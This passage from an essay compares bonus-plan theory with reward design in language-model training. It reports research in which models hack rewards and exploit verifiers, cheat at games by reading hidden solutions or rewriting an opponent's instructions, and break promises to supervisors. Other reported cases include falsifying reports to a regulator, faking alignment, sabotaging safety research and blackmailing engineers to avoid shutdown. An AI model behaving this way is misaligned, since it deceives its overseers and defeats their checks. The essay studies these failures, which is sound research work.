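on average. A developer who adds this judge's score to an exact verifier's should shrink the judge's weight by the same factor, to half if $\sigma=1$. The formula has the same shape as the one for a nervous manager, with no $\rho$ in it. It is also too optimistic, because training seeks out the errors, as Mahmoud and colleagues found with their weak judge. A discount chosen at the start would soon be too small.

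A small but systematic error can outweigh a large correct reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that passes through an intermediate state on the way to its goal. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 20 but can be reached only once every 100 steps, an average of 0.2 per step. If the reward function mistakenly gives 1 per step for staying at the intermediate state, the agent gets five times as much reward by never leaving it. The multitask model does not capture this because its agent chooses effort only once.

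Risk-neutral agents can also create noise of their own. In *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent*, Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2018) study an agent who can freely gamble with results. If the agent is risk-neutral and has limited liability, linear pay is best for the principal, because a bonus that jumps at a threshold encourages gambling. Mehta and Chen's rubric reward has such a jump, with an extra 0.5 for meeting every criterion. A style of answer that reliably meets eight of ten criteria earns 0.8. One that meets all ten half the time and only five otherwise earns 1.0 on average, although it meets fewer criteria overall. A patient asking about a drug dose would probably prefer the reliable style.

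An experiment could distinguish harmless noise from exploitable noise. A developer would train two models on scores from an exact verifier, with errors of the same size added. One model would get new random errors each time, and the other would get the same errors for similar answers. The new errors should mostly slow learning, while the repeated ones should lower final accuracy. If both models reached the same accuracy, exploitable errors would be a poor reason to give noisy terms low weights.

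## How training on a reward differs from being paid under a plan

The hotel manager can read the contract in January and, because profit carries half the bonus, might start renting out the ballroom on weekdays for the first time. A language model in training has no such contract, and the reward's weights affect it only through the scores of answers it has already written. This difference remains even without the multitask theory's assumptions about costly effort and risk, because the theory still starts from an agent who knows the plan and chooses how to act.

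### Behaviour that never appears

Even a huge reward has no direct effect on a behaviour that never appears during training. A small GRPO run might use 2,400 prompts with 16 answers each, or 38,400 answers in all. If a useful habit, such as checking a result by a second method, appears in one answer out of 10,000, it would appear about four times in the run. If it appears in one answer out of a million, there is a 96% chance that the run never contains it. A firm that wants something new from a manager can describe it in the plan, but a developer has to make the behaviour appear first, for instance by asking for it in the prompt or by training on worked examples beforehand.

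Weights also lose some of their force in training. A manager who knows that correctness determines 90% of the bonus has a reason to keep looking for correct methods after a bad month. Qwen3-4B, trained with the same weights, could learn only from answers it happened to write, and it drifted into guessing.

### Traits that the reward doesn't mention

Reinforcement also strengthens whatever happens to accompany success. Suppose a share $p$ of a model's answers begin by restating the question. Those answers earn an average reward of $r_1$ and the others earn $r_0$. In the simplest version of the update, an answer's probability rises or falls in proportion to how far its reward is from the average. One update of size $\epsilon$ then changes the share by

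$$\Delta p = \epsilon\,p\,(1-p)\,(r_1-r_0)$$

With $p=10\%$, $r_1=0.8$, $r_0=0.4$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the share rises to about 10.4%, and it keeps rising as long as the gap in reward lasts. The reward has no term for restating the question, and restating it may not make an answer more likely to be correct, since careful answers may just tend to begin that way.

If $p$ is zero, the formula gives no change. When $p$ is above zero, a trait that starts at one in a million takes only about twice as long to reach half of all answers as one that starts at one in a thousand. But this calculation describes averages, and a real run may end before the rarer trait appears.

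The formula is a special case of the *Price equation*, which biologists use to relate the change in a trait to how strongly the trait is associated with reproductive success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to GRPO, starting with a simple policy that picks from a fixed list of actions. Each action either has a trait or lacks it, and the reward depends on a separate hidden quality. Traits became more or less common depending on whether they were associated with high or low reward.

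People can be superstitious about what earned them a bonus too. But a hotel manager who earns a big bonus in a year when the lobby had fresh lilies can at least ask whether the lilies helped, whereas a training update has no step for checking whether a particular behavior contributed to the reward.

### Early luck

Suppose a model tries an unusual method once in a group of eight answers. If that answer is the only correct one, its advantage is +2.65. If it fails and one ordinary answer succeeds, its advantage is −0.38, so a lucky first try pushes the method up seven times as hard as an unlucky one pushes it down. After a success, the model uses the method more often, which gives the method more chances to succeed. An equally good method that failed on its first few tries may stay too rare to be tried again.

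One example is a toy project, *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), in which Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, set its own reward. After each answer, Zhong asked the model for a number from 0 to 9, without giving criteria, and used that number as the reward in GRPO. Most of the prompts were questions about the model itself. Zhong ran the training 60 times from the same starting model, with the same prompts in the same order. Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba. The trained versions took on identities including Llama-3 and the Guardian Angel of China. One learned to say that its answer was complete and deserved full marks.

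Zhong worded the request for a number in two ways, with 30 runs each, so the runs weren't all identical. Also, when a model sets its own reward, nothing outside the model keeps the runs similar. An exact verifier would leave less room for drift, though runs could still diverge on anything it doesn't check, such as tone. A developer choosing weights therefore can't separate their effect from chance with only one run per set of weights.

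### When the reward ends

British doctors recorded less screening once the payments for it stopped, and standards at nursing homes fell after inspections. People compare what a task earns them now with the time and effort it takes. A deployed model, by contrast, receives no reward, and its parameters stay fixed until someone trains it again, so it keeps the behavior it learned in training.

A model keeps the habits it learned in training after the reward stops. This is convenient when the reward was good, since nobody has to keep rewarding correct arithmetic. When the reward was faulty, deleting the faulty term doesn't remove the habit, and the developer has to retrain the model or train a new one. In September 2026, after cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported renewed efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misconduct, alongside more alignment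 training. It conceded that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misconduct this severe.

A model's habit of behaving well can also depend on cues that a grader is checking. If it does, the model's conduct may change when those cues disappear, much as the nursing homes' did. Whether this happens depends on whether the model has come to aim at the reward itself.

### How far models aim at the reward

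Unlike the mechanisms described so far, *reward-seeking* requires the model to know that a reward exists and to act on that knowledge. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. The agent could get a high reward by trying to write working code, pass the tests, please the reward model, or maximize the total. As long as all four motives lead to the same answers, the reward can't distinguish them.

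In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing a model's beliefs about its grader changed its behaviour. For each belief, they generated about 4,600 documents, such as blog posts, memos and academic papers, set in a world where the belief was true. In one such world, OpenAI's automatic grader prefers one style of Python code and the company's leadership prefers another. They trained one copy of a model on those documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy writes code in the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is following the grader's preferences rather than the leadership's.

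It matters that the grader and the users want different things, because a model that learned only the grader's taste might reasonably infer that users share it. Højmark and colleagues also avoided stating the preference in the prompt, since a capable model might recognise a test and give the answer it thinks the testers want.

Researchers tested the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the party each model was trained to please, but the user-pleasing model sided slightly with the grader on three of four evaluations. The original model already leaned toward the grader, and the user-pleasing role was learned least well of the three.

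They then took four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from one run of reinforcement learning without safety training. Later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones. The snapshots' choices between users, leadership and a fictional European law changed much less, so the later ones had not simply become more responsive to authorities in general. The rise was clear on two of the four main coding evaluations, and results were mixed on the other two.

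The most striking result comes from a test of honesty in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then finds that it can finish the job only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each column, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference to the grader's.

| Snapshot of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
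|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents in the left-hand column taught it little. Those documents also said that the leadership wanted honesty, which hardly changed the model's behavior, whereas learning that the grader wanted honesty changed it enormously. The pattern was the same in a second test, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

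A model that seeks reward behaves like an employee who has read the bonus plan. The more a model seeks reward, the better the evidence on pay should predict its behaviour. But the model acts on what it believes the reward to be, so if it wrongly thinks that length carries most of the weight, it will favour length.

Training a model to cheat on tests strengthens its tendency to shift towards the grader's preference. For one choice of coding style, such training raised the average shift from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model.

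Reward-seeking doesn't always increase with training. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiers, and did not find the effect. One open model can't overturn the o3 result, but the two results together suggest that the amount or kind of training matters. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, the cheating that developers see in current systems, such as hardcoding the answers to test cases, is still somewhat incoherent, so it would be premature to assume that every model that cheats has a stable goal.

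Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations, suggests why the kind of training might matter. It introduces a formula that breaks the change in a trait's frequency into the training pressures behind it, and the team checked the formula on several training set-ups. The paper predicts that, with computing power held fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

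Suppose a training run has 10,000 updates spread evenly over 10 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind is reinforced by 1,000 updates. If the run has 1,000 kinds of task instead, the trick is reinforced by 10. The habit of working out what the grader checks is useful on every task, so all 10,000 updates reinforce it in both runs. The example exaggerates by assuming that the habit transfers perfectly and the tricks don't transfer at all, but it suggests that a developer who adds environments to stop a model from learning narrow tricks may be strengthening the general habit.

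### Conduct that spreads to other situations

In the multitask model, a manager who learns to inflate the guest survey only wastes some effort and collects some undeserved pay. A late 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues found that similar cheating in a language model had much wider effects. The researchers first gave the model information about ways to cheat. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes how models in that study that discovered how to cheat on coding tasks during training then misbehaved on unrelated tests. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, every measure of misconduct rose sharply when the model learned to cheat, although nobody had trained it for the other behaviour. The model faked agreement with its developers' aims and sabotaged safety research.

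The equivalent in a hotel would be a manager who starts by pestering guests for high scores and months later is destroying the auditors' files. One kind of dishonesty may well lead to others in people too, but the field studies of pay looked for neglected work, so they can't show how often this happens.

*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists three remedies that worked in Anthropic's study: preventing the cheating, adding safety training on varied prompts, and *inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that the exploit is acceptable. Inoculation prompting would make no sense as a change to a bonus plan, because the act and its reward stay the same. It changes whether the model learns to cheat against instructions or to do as it is told. Højmark and colleagues call it a partial remedy that can still generalise badly.

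Models learn to cheat more reliably than they go on to other misconduct. Golechha and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consistently reproduced the cheating with open models on programming-contest problems, but only some of the wider misconduct. The study that describes the three remedies found that models trained only with reinforcement learning cheated but did not show the worst behaviour. These results may differ from Anthropic's because its model had read material about cheating, although the models and tasks also differed. Cheating itself is easy to produce. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models often learned to exploit loopholes built into four games without being told to.

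Training can also spread good conduct beyond the cases it covers. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) follows up on Anthropic's earlier finding that models from across the industry sometimes did terrible things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid a shutdown. Training older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced the models' own misconduct on one such test to about zero. Training directly on cases that resembled the test also improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Bonuses often have the same limitation, since rewarding a measure can improve the measure and little else. The effect of the advice training has no obvious counterpart in bonus plans, because a firm wouldn't expect a manager to stop padding expenses after a year of giving customers good advice.

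At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues mixed a small amount of reinforcement learning on traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction into a model's broader training. That model did better on over 80% of more than 50 benchmarks than one trained with the same computing power but without that material. The gains extended to tests of deception and reward hacking. Both studies come from companies assessing their own models. If the results hold up, a developer can't judge a minor reward term only by its effect on the quality it scores, because the term may also change behaviour on prompts where it isn't applied.

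### Agents that know their targets

An AI agent in use can face something much closer to a bonus plan. Its instructions may include a goal and the consequences of missing it. The agent can then choose how to respond, as a manager does, and its choice does not update the model.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), Roth, Samanta and colleagues measured how often agents cheat to win text-based games such as Wordle. They gave each agent a simulated file system containing four planted shortcuts. An agent could read a hidden solution, exploit a bug in the game's code, read its opponent's private instructions, or rewrite them. A program recorded every use, so nobody had to judge the agent's motives from its transcript. The table shows the share of runs in which a model took each shortcut, for six of the 12 models tested.

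| Model | Hidden solution | Bug | Read opponent's instructions | Rewrote them | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 3% | 3% | 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 9.5% |
| o3 | 29% | 35% | 0% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 8% | 34% | 31% | 20.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 6% | 25.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56% | 32% | 26% | 0% | 28.5% |
| All 12 models | 13% | 35% | 18% | 4% | 17.2% |

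The averages hide most of the differences. Gemini rarely used the bug but rewrote its opponent's instructions in nearly a third of runs, which almost no other model did. Small gaps mean little. Only five games contained the bug and each model played each of them five times, so GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 differ by about two runs in the bug column. The counts may also include some innocent curiosity, since opening the hidden file counted as cheating whatever the agent did next. Newer models don't necessarily cheat less. Højmark and colleagues cite the evaluation group METR, which recorded a higher rate of cheating for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

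Most models cheated more as the games got harder, for example when they had fewer guesses at Wordle. The manager Matějka and Ray describe gives up on a target that is out of reach and works on something else. An agent with one target has nothing else to work on, so a shortcut becomes more attractive as succeeding honestly gets harder.

Raising the stakes had little effect. Roth and colleagues told one group of agents simply to win, a second to expect a reward for winning and a punishment for losing, and a third that their existence depended on winning and that a loser would be replaced. Claude and Gemini cheated less under the heavier threats. An outright ban reduced cheating more than the threats did, though no model stopped completely.

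A manager's bonus is money, whereas nothing happened to Roth and colleagues' agents whether they won or lost, and the agents may already have been trying as hard as they could. They may also have suspected a test. Højmark and colleagues taught models beliefs through documents to avoid that suspicion, and some models in their trials did treat a stated grader preference as a trap. Changing what the late o3 snapshot believed the grader rewarded shifted its behavior by 78 percentage points. This doesn't conflict with Roth and colleagues' result, because they changed how much was at stake but not what was rewarded. A direct test of whether the evidence on bonus weights applies to AI agents would give an agent several targets at once, change their stated weights between runs, and record how it divided its work.

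In another experiment, three models each played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones. They usually needed several games to find the hidden solution, and a model that had used it once almost always used it again. Their parameters did not change between games, so the record of a successful shortcut in memory was enough to make the next one more likely.

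## Alternatives to a fixed weighted sum

When changing the weights doesn't solve a problem, firms and developers often leave them alone and change the formula. For example, raising the weight on profit doesn't motivate a hotel manager who gave up on the profit target in March, and lowering the weight on brevity mostly delays the point at which a model trained with GRPO starts to guess.

### Conditions that come before the rest

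Under the helicopter operator Bristow Group's *FY 2019 Annual Incentive Compensation Plan* (2018), half of a bonus depended on individual performance, a quarter on return on invested capital (ROIC, profit as a share of the money tied up in the business), and an eighth each on air accidents and the rate of recorded injuries. Participants also had to certify in writing that they had followed the company's code of conduct before receiving a bonus. A death in the company's operations reduced both safety parts to zero for everyone in the plan, with a possible exception for deaths on rescue flights.

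The condition on deaths was weaker than it sounds. If ROIC rose by two points, the ROIC part paid three times its target, or 75% of the whole target bonus. An employee with an ordinary individual rating would then have collected 125% of the target bonus in a year with a fatal crash. After one death, the safety parts also paid nothing for preventing another.

Bonus cuts at Australian companies also don't always grow with the number of deaths. *Are executive pay outcomes sufficiently impacted by fatalities?* (Guerdon Associates, 2025) found nine companies in the ASX100, an index of large listed firms, that disclosed deaths and cut executives' bonuses over two years. The most common cut was 10%, and a company with five deaths made the same cut as companies with one. Guerdon Associates, a pay consultancy, concludes that boards need some discretion on top of any formula.

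Firms may also have to wait to learn whether someone met a condition. According to Guerdon Associates' *It has been a bad year for fatalities*, Australia's financial regulator would expect the firms it covers to hold back bonuses until an investigation ends. AI developers usually avoid this delay when a program checks a mathematical answer, because the check finishes before the training update.

The exact form of the condition matters a great deal in training. In *Adverse Specialization*, MacDonald and Marx (2001) studied an agent who would rather concentrate on one activity and a principal who needs several. They found that the principal should give large rewards only for success on several activities at once. A developer who applied this literally would give a reward of 1 to an answer that is both correct and short, and 0 to any other answer. Li and colleagues tried that rule alongside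 their gate, which multiplies the credit for brevity by the score for correctness.

The table applies each rule to their simplified model, with the same chances as before. A short guess is right 10% of the time. A serious attempt is right 91% of the time, but it is both right and short only 10% of the time.

| Answer | Plain sum | Both or nothing | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and short | 2 | 1 | 1 |
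| Wrong but short | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right but long | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average for guessing | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average for a serious attempt | 1.01 | 0.10 | 0.51 |

The gate and the both-or-nothing rule each remove the reward for brevity alone. But the both-or-nothing rule also removes the reward for a right answer that runs long, so a serious attempt earns no more than a guess. In real training with that rule, Qwen3-4B's answers shrank to 9 tokens and it solved 22% of problems, compared with 58% under the gate. This is consistent with MacDonald and Marx, because their principal wants the activities together, whereas a developer who would accept a long correct answer has to give it some reward.

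The gate also preserved most of the accuracy with more than one secondary term. When Li and colleagues rewarded brevity and negative answers at the same time, the gated models kept 82% and 90% of the accuracy they reached with correctness-only training. Models trained with the plain sum kept 4% to 5%.

### What a gate does to the gating measure

A gate puts all the pressure on the measure that opens it. Suppose a model finds a short wrong answer that fools the checker. Fooling the checker raises the reward from 1 to 2 under the plain sum and from 0 to 1 under the gate, so under the gate the answer earns nothing unless it fools the checker.

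Models can quickly learn to exploit a flawed verifier. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained a model with GRPO against one for 20 rounds, using 320 answers in all. The share of test answers that the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The pattern was the same in all five runs. The experiment had no secondary terms, but a gate based on this verifier would have opened for almost every wrong answer. The exploit was easy to learn in this case because more than half of the answers the verifier accepted were already wrong at the start.

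The hotel has the same weakness if the owner makes a profit of $1.7m a condition for the whole bonus. Raising profit from just under $1.7m to exactly $1.7m then earns the manager the $7,500 for guests and staff. In the original contract it earns nothing, because the profit score starts from zero at that level. The manager could probably make up the difference by putting off a repair until January.

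For tasks so hard that the gate almost never opens, Verma suggests training on worked examples first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier tasks. Partial credit makes the gate easier to open but may also let the model earn reward without solving the problem.

Developers can also leave penalties outside the gate, so that wrong answers still incur them. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) describes a model for medical questions that earns its main reward only for a correct answer in the proper format. The model receives −1 for a wrong answer in a format that the designers associate with reward hacking. However, designers can only list tricks they have already seen.

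### Floors, caps and constraints

Unlike a gate, a constraint sets a minimum for the secondary measures and doesn't reward improvement beyond it. For example, an owner might pay the hotel manager for profit alone, provided the guest score stays above 80.

Floors and caps in bonus plans also limit how much one measure can change the bonus. In Bristow's plan, the ROIC part fell to zero if ROIC dropped by one point and stopped growing once ROIC had risen by two. No one could earn more than 250% of the target bonus. But a manager who is far below a floor has nothing more to lose, and may push bad news into the current year so that next year looks like a recovery. Bristow's plan dealt with this by measuring the next year's change from the floor instead of the actual result. If ROIC fell from 8% to 4%, the next year's starting point would be 7%, so a rise to 6% would earn nothing. With 4% as the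 starting point, the same rise would earn triple pay.

In training, a constraint applies to a model's average score on a reward term. Safe RLHF, an early method from 2023, scores helpfulness and harm separately and raises helpfulness while holding average harm under a limit. Constrained PPO, which Moskovitz and colleagues introduced the same year, limits the reward itself. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), developers first train without a constraint and compare the reward with a better judge's scores to find the level at which more reward stops helping. They then train a model to reach that level while staying as close as possible to the starting model.

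Such methods usually enforce the limit through a price. Suppose a developer wants at least a share $\tau$ of answers to be short. The model trains on $R_P+\nu R_A$, where $R_P$ is correctness and $R_A$ is brevity, and after each step the price $\nu$ changes to

$$\nu_{t+1}=\max\{0,\ \nu_t+\alpha(\tau-\bar R_A)\}$$

where $\bar R_A$ is the share of short answers and $\alpha$ sets how fast the price moves. The price rises when too few answers are short and falls when enough are. The constraint has become a weighted sum that adjusts its own weight.

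The limits of weighted sums apply here too. Among the earlier policies Careful (80% correct, 20% short), Middle (65% and 45%) and Terse (40% and 100%), a developer who required 45% short answers and could choose directly would take Middle, which no weighted sum can select. When the weight on brevity is below 0.5 the best policy is Careful, and above 0.5 it is Terse, so training can swing between the two and meet the requirement only on average over time. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses a related difficulty with a method whose final policy provably converges, so developers don't have to rely on an average over the whole run.

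Li and colleagues tested a version of Moskovitz's method with $\tau=0.5$, $\alpha=0.05$ and a starting weight of 0.5 on the brevity bonus. Once nearly every answer was short, the weight fell by about 0.025 a step and reached zero in about twenty steps. The model then trained on correctness alone, but Qwen3-4B still finished with 9-token answers and solved 22% of problems. It had probably stopped writing out solutions by the time the weight reached zero, leaving few good attempts to reinforce. Reducing the weight would have helped little before then, because under GRPO the size of a bonus has no effect in a group where every answer is wrong. A minimum requirement for correctness wouldn't fix those groups either, because their answers would still differ only in brevity.

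### Weights that nobody can predict

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, analyse when an employer should hide the weights in a pay scheme to give workers a reason to put effort into every task. Students likewise have a reason to study the whole syllabus when they don't know which topics an exam will cover.

In one model, an agent divides effort between two tasks and finds one of them easier, but the employer doesn't know which. If the contract pays the same published rate for both, the agent does only the easier task. The employer can instead use a contract in which a coin flip, made after the work is done, decides which task earns the higher rate. An agent who dislikes risk then works on both tasks as insurance.

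Suppose effort on the harder task costs 1.2 times as much as effort on the easier one. With the coin flip, one task pays 2.2 per unit and the other nothing.

| Pay scheme | Agent's risk aversion | Effort on the easier task | Effort on the harder task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rate of 1 on each task | Any | 1.00 | 0 |
| Coin flip | 1 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Coin flip | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| Coin flip | 0 | 1.10 | 0 |

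This balance costs the employer more because all the variable pay now depends on one measure at a high rate. If the two measures are equally noisy and their errors are unrelated, the agent needs about 2.4 times as much extra salary to compensate for the noise as under the published rates.

Ederer and colleagues prove that published weights work better than a coin flip if the employer knows which task the agent finds easier, if the agent isn't risk-averse enough, or if the employer has little need for balance. They consider only pay that is linear after the coin flip. They accept that a more complicated published contract could match the coin flip at lower cost, but think it would be hard to describe and understand.

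Their evidence is about gaming under published rules, such as law schools that cut full-time places to raise their median test scores in a ranking, and doesn't test random weights. The bank whose supervisors kept changing the criteria isn't a good test either, because the supervisors leaned towards financial results and managers could guess this.

Random weights help in some training runs, even though a model in training has no aversion to risk and so, by the bottom row of the table, they should have no effect. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained models on medical and science rubrics and removed a random share of the criteria at each step. During training, GPT-4o-mini scored all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO could still compare them. The scores below are for Qwen3-8B on separate benchmarks and come from a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

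| Criteria dropped | Medical, best score | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, best score | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria barely changed the best scores, but it slowed the decline afterwards. Yang and colleagues attribute the slower decline to noise. If one answer beats its group by a full point on a single criterion, and another beats it by a quarter of a point on each of four equally weighted criteria, dropping half the criteria at random halves the average lead of both. But the single-criterion lead varies twice as much from step to step, so training reinforces a trick aimed at that criterion less steadily. They call this explanation an intuition, not an established mechanism.

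Randomly dropping criteria stops helping if too many are dropped. At a 60% drop rate, the medical score late in training was slightly below that of ordinary training. The method also fails when criteria repeat each other. If three criteria measure the same thing, dropping each with a 50% chance drops all three only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues did better by dropping similar criteria together.

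Randomly dropping a reward term gives much less protection when the reward has only two terms and one of them is easy. Li and colleagues dropped the auxiliary term in a random half of the groups. With the brevity bonus, the two Qwen models kept 54% and 40% of the accuracy they had when rewarded only for correctness. With the negative-answer bonus, the smaller model collapsed while the larger one was almost unharmed. In the groups that kept the bonus, a guess still earned the same reward as before.

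### Weaker incentives

If a firm can't make its measures trustworthy, it can tie less money to them. Bristow's target bonuses ranged from 10% of salary in the lowest grades to 45% in the highest. For someone on $40,000 in the lowest grade, the injury rate was worth $500 a year at target, hardly enough to justify hiding a colleague's injury. For an executive on $200,000 in the highest grade, it was worth $11,250. The small bonus protects the injury records but also gives the junior employee little financial reason to prevent injuries.

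The nearest equivalent in training is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Its usual form is the *KL divergence*, which measures how differently two models spread probability over possible answers. The best policy has the same form as under an entropy bonus, except that it also depends on the starting model's probability $\pi_0(y)$ of each answer $y$:

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

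Here $R(y)$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model guesses once in a thousand answers. The table shows how common guessing becomes if a guess earns 1.10 and a serious attempt earns 1.01, as under the plain sum. It also shows how common a sound new method becomes if it starts equally rare and raises the reward from 0 to 1.

| Strength of the penalty, $\beta$ | Guessing | Sound new method |
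|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 89% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 96% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

A medium penalty blocks the guess and allows the good method, as a developer wants, but only because the guess brings a small gain. On a problem so hard that serious attempts nearly always earn nothing, a guess that earns the brevity reward also raises the reward from 0 to 1, so the penalty allows it too. Li and colleagues tried a weak penalty of 0.01 and a strong penalty of 1, the two extremes in the table.

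Stopping early is simpler. In Yang and colleagues' medical run without dropout, the stronger judge's score peaked at about step 240. Stopping there would have given 31.2, more than the late average of any dropout run, and on science the advantage would have been about ten points. These comparisons overstate the advantage a little, because the best of about thirty checks is partly luck. The developer also needs a way to detect the peak. The training judge's score on the medical benchmark kept rising to 72% while the stronger judge's fell, and the stronger judge costs twenty times as much to run. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking a model against human judgements not used in its training.

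Stopping is less of a loss for a developer than for a firm in one respect, because the model keeps what it has learned. But a model stopped at step 240 misses anything the reward would have correctly trained it to do after that, and models tend to learn hard skills late.
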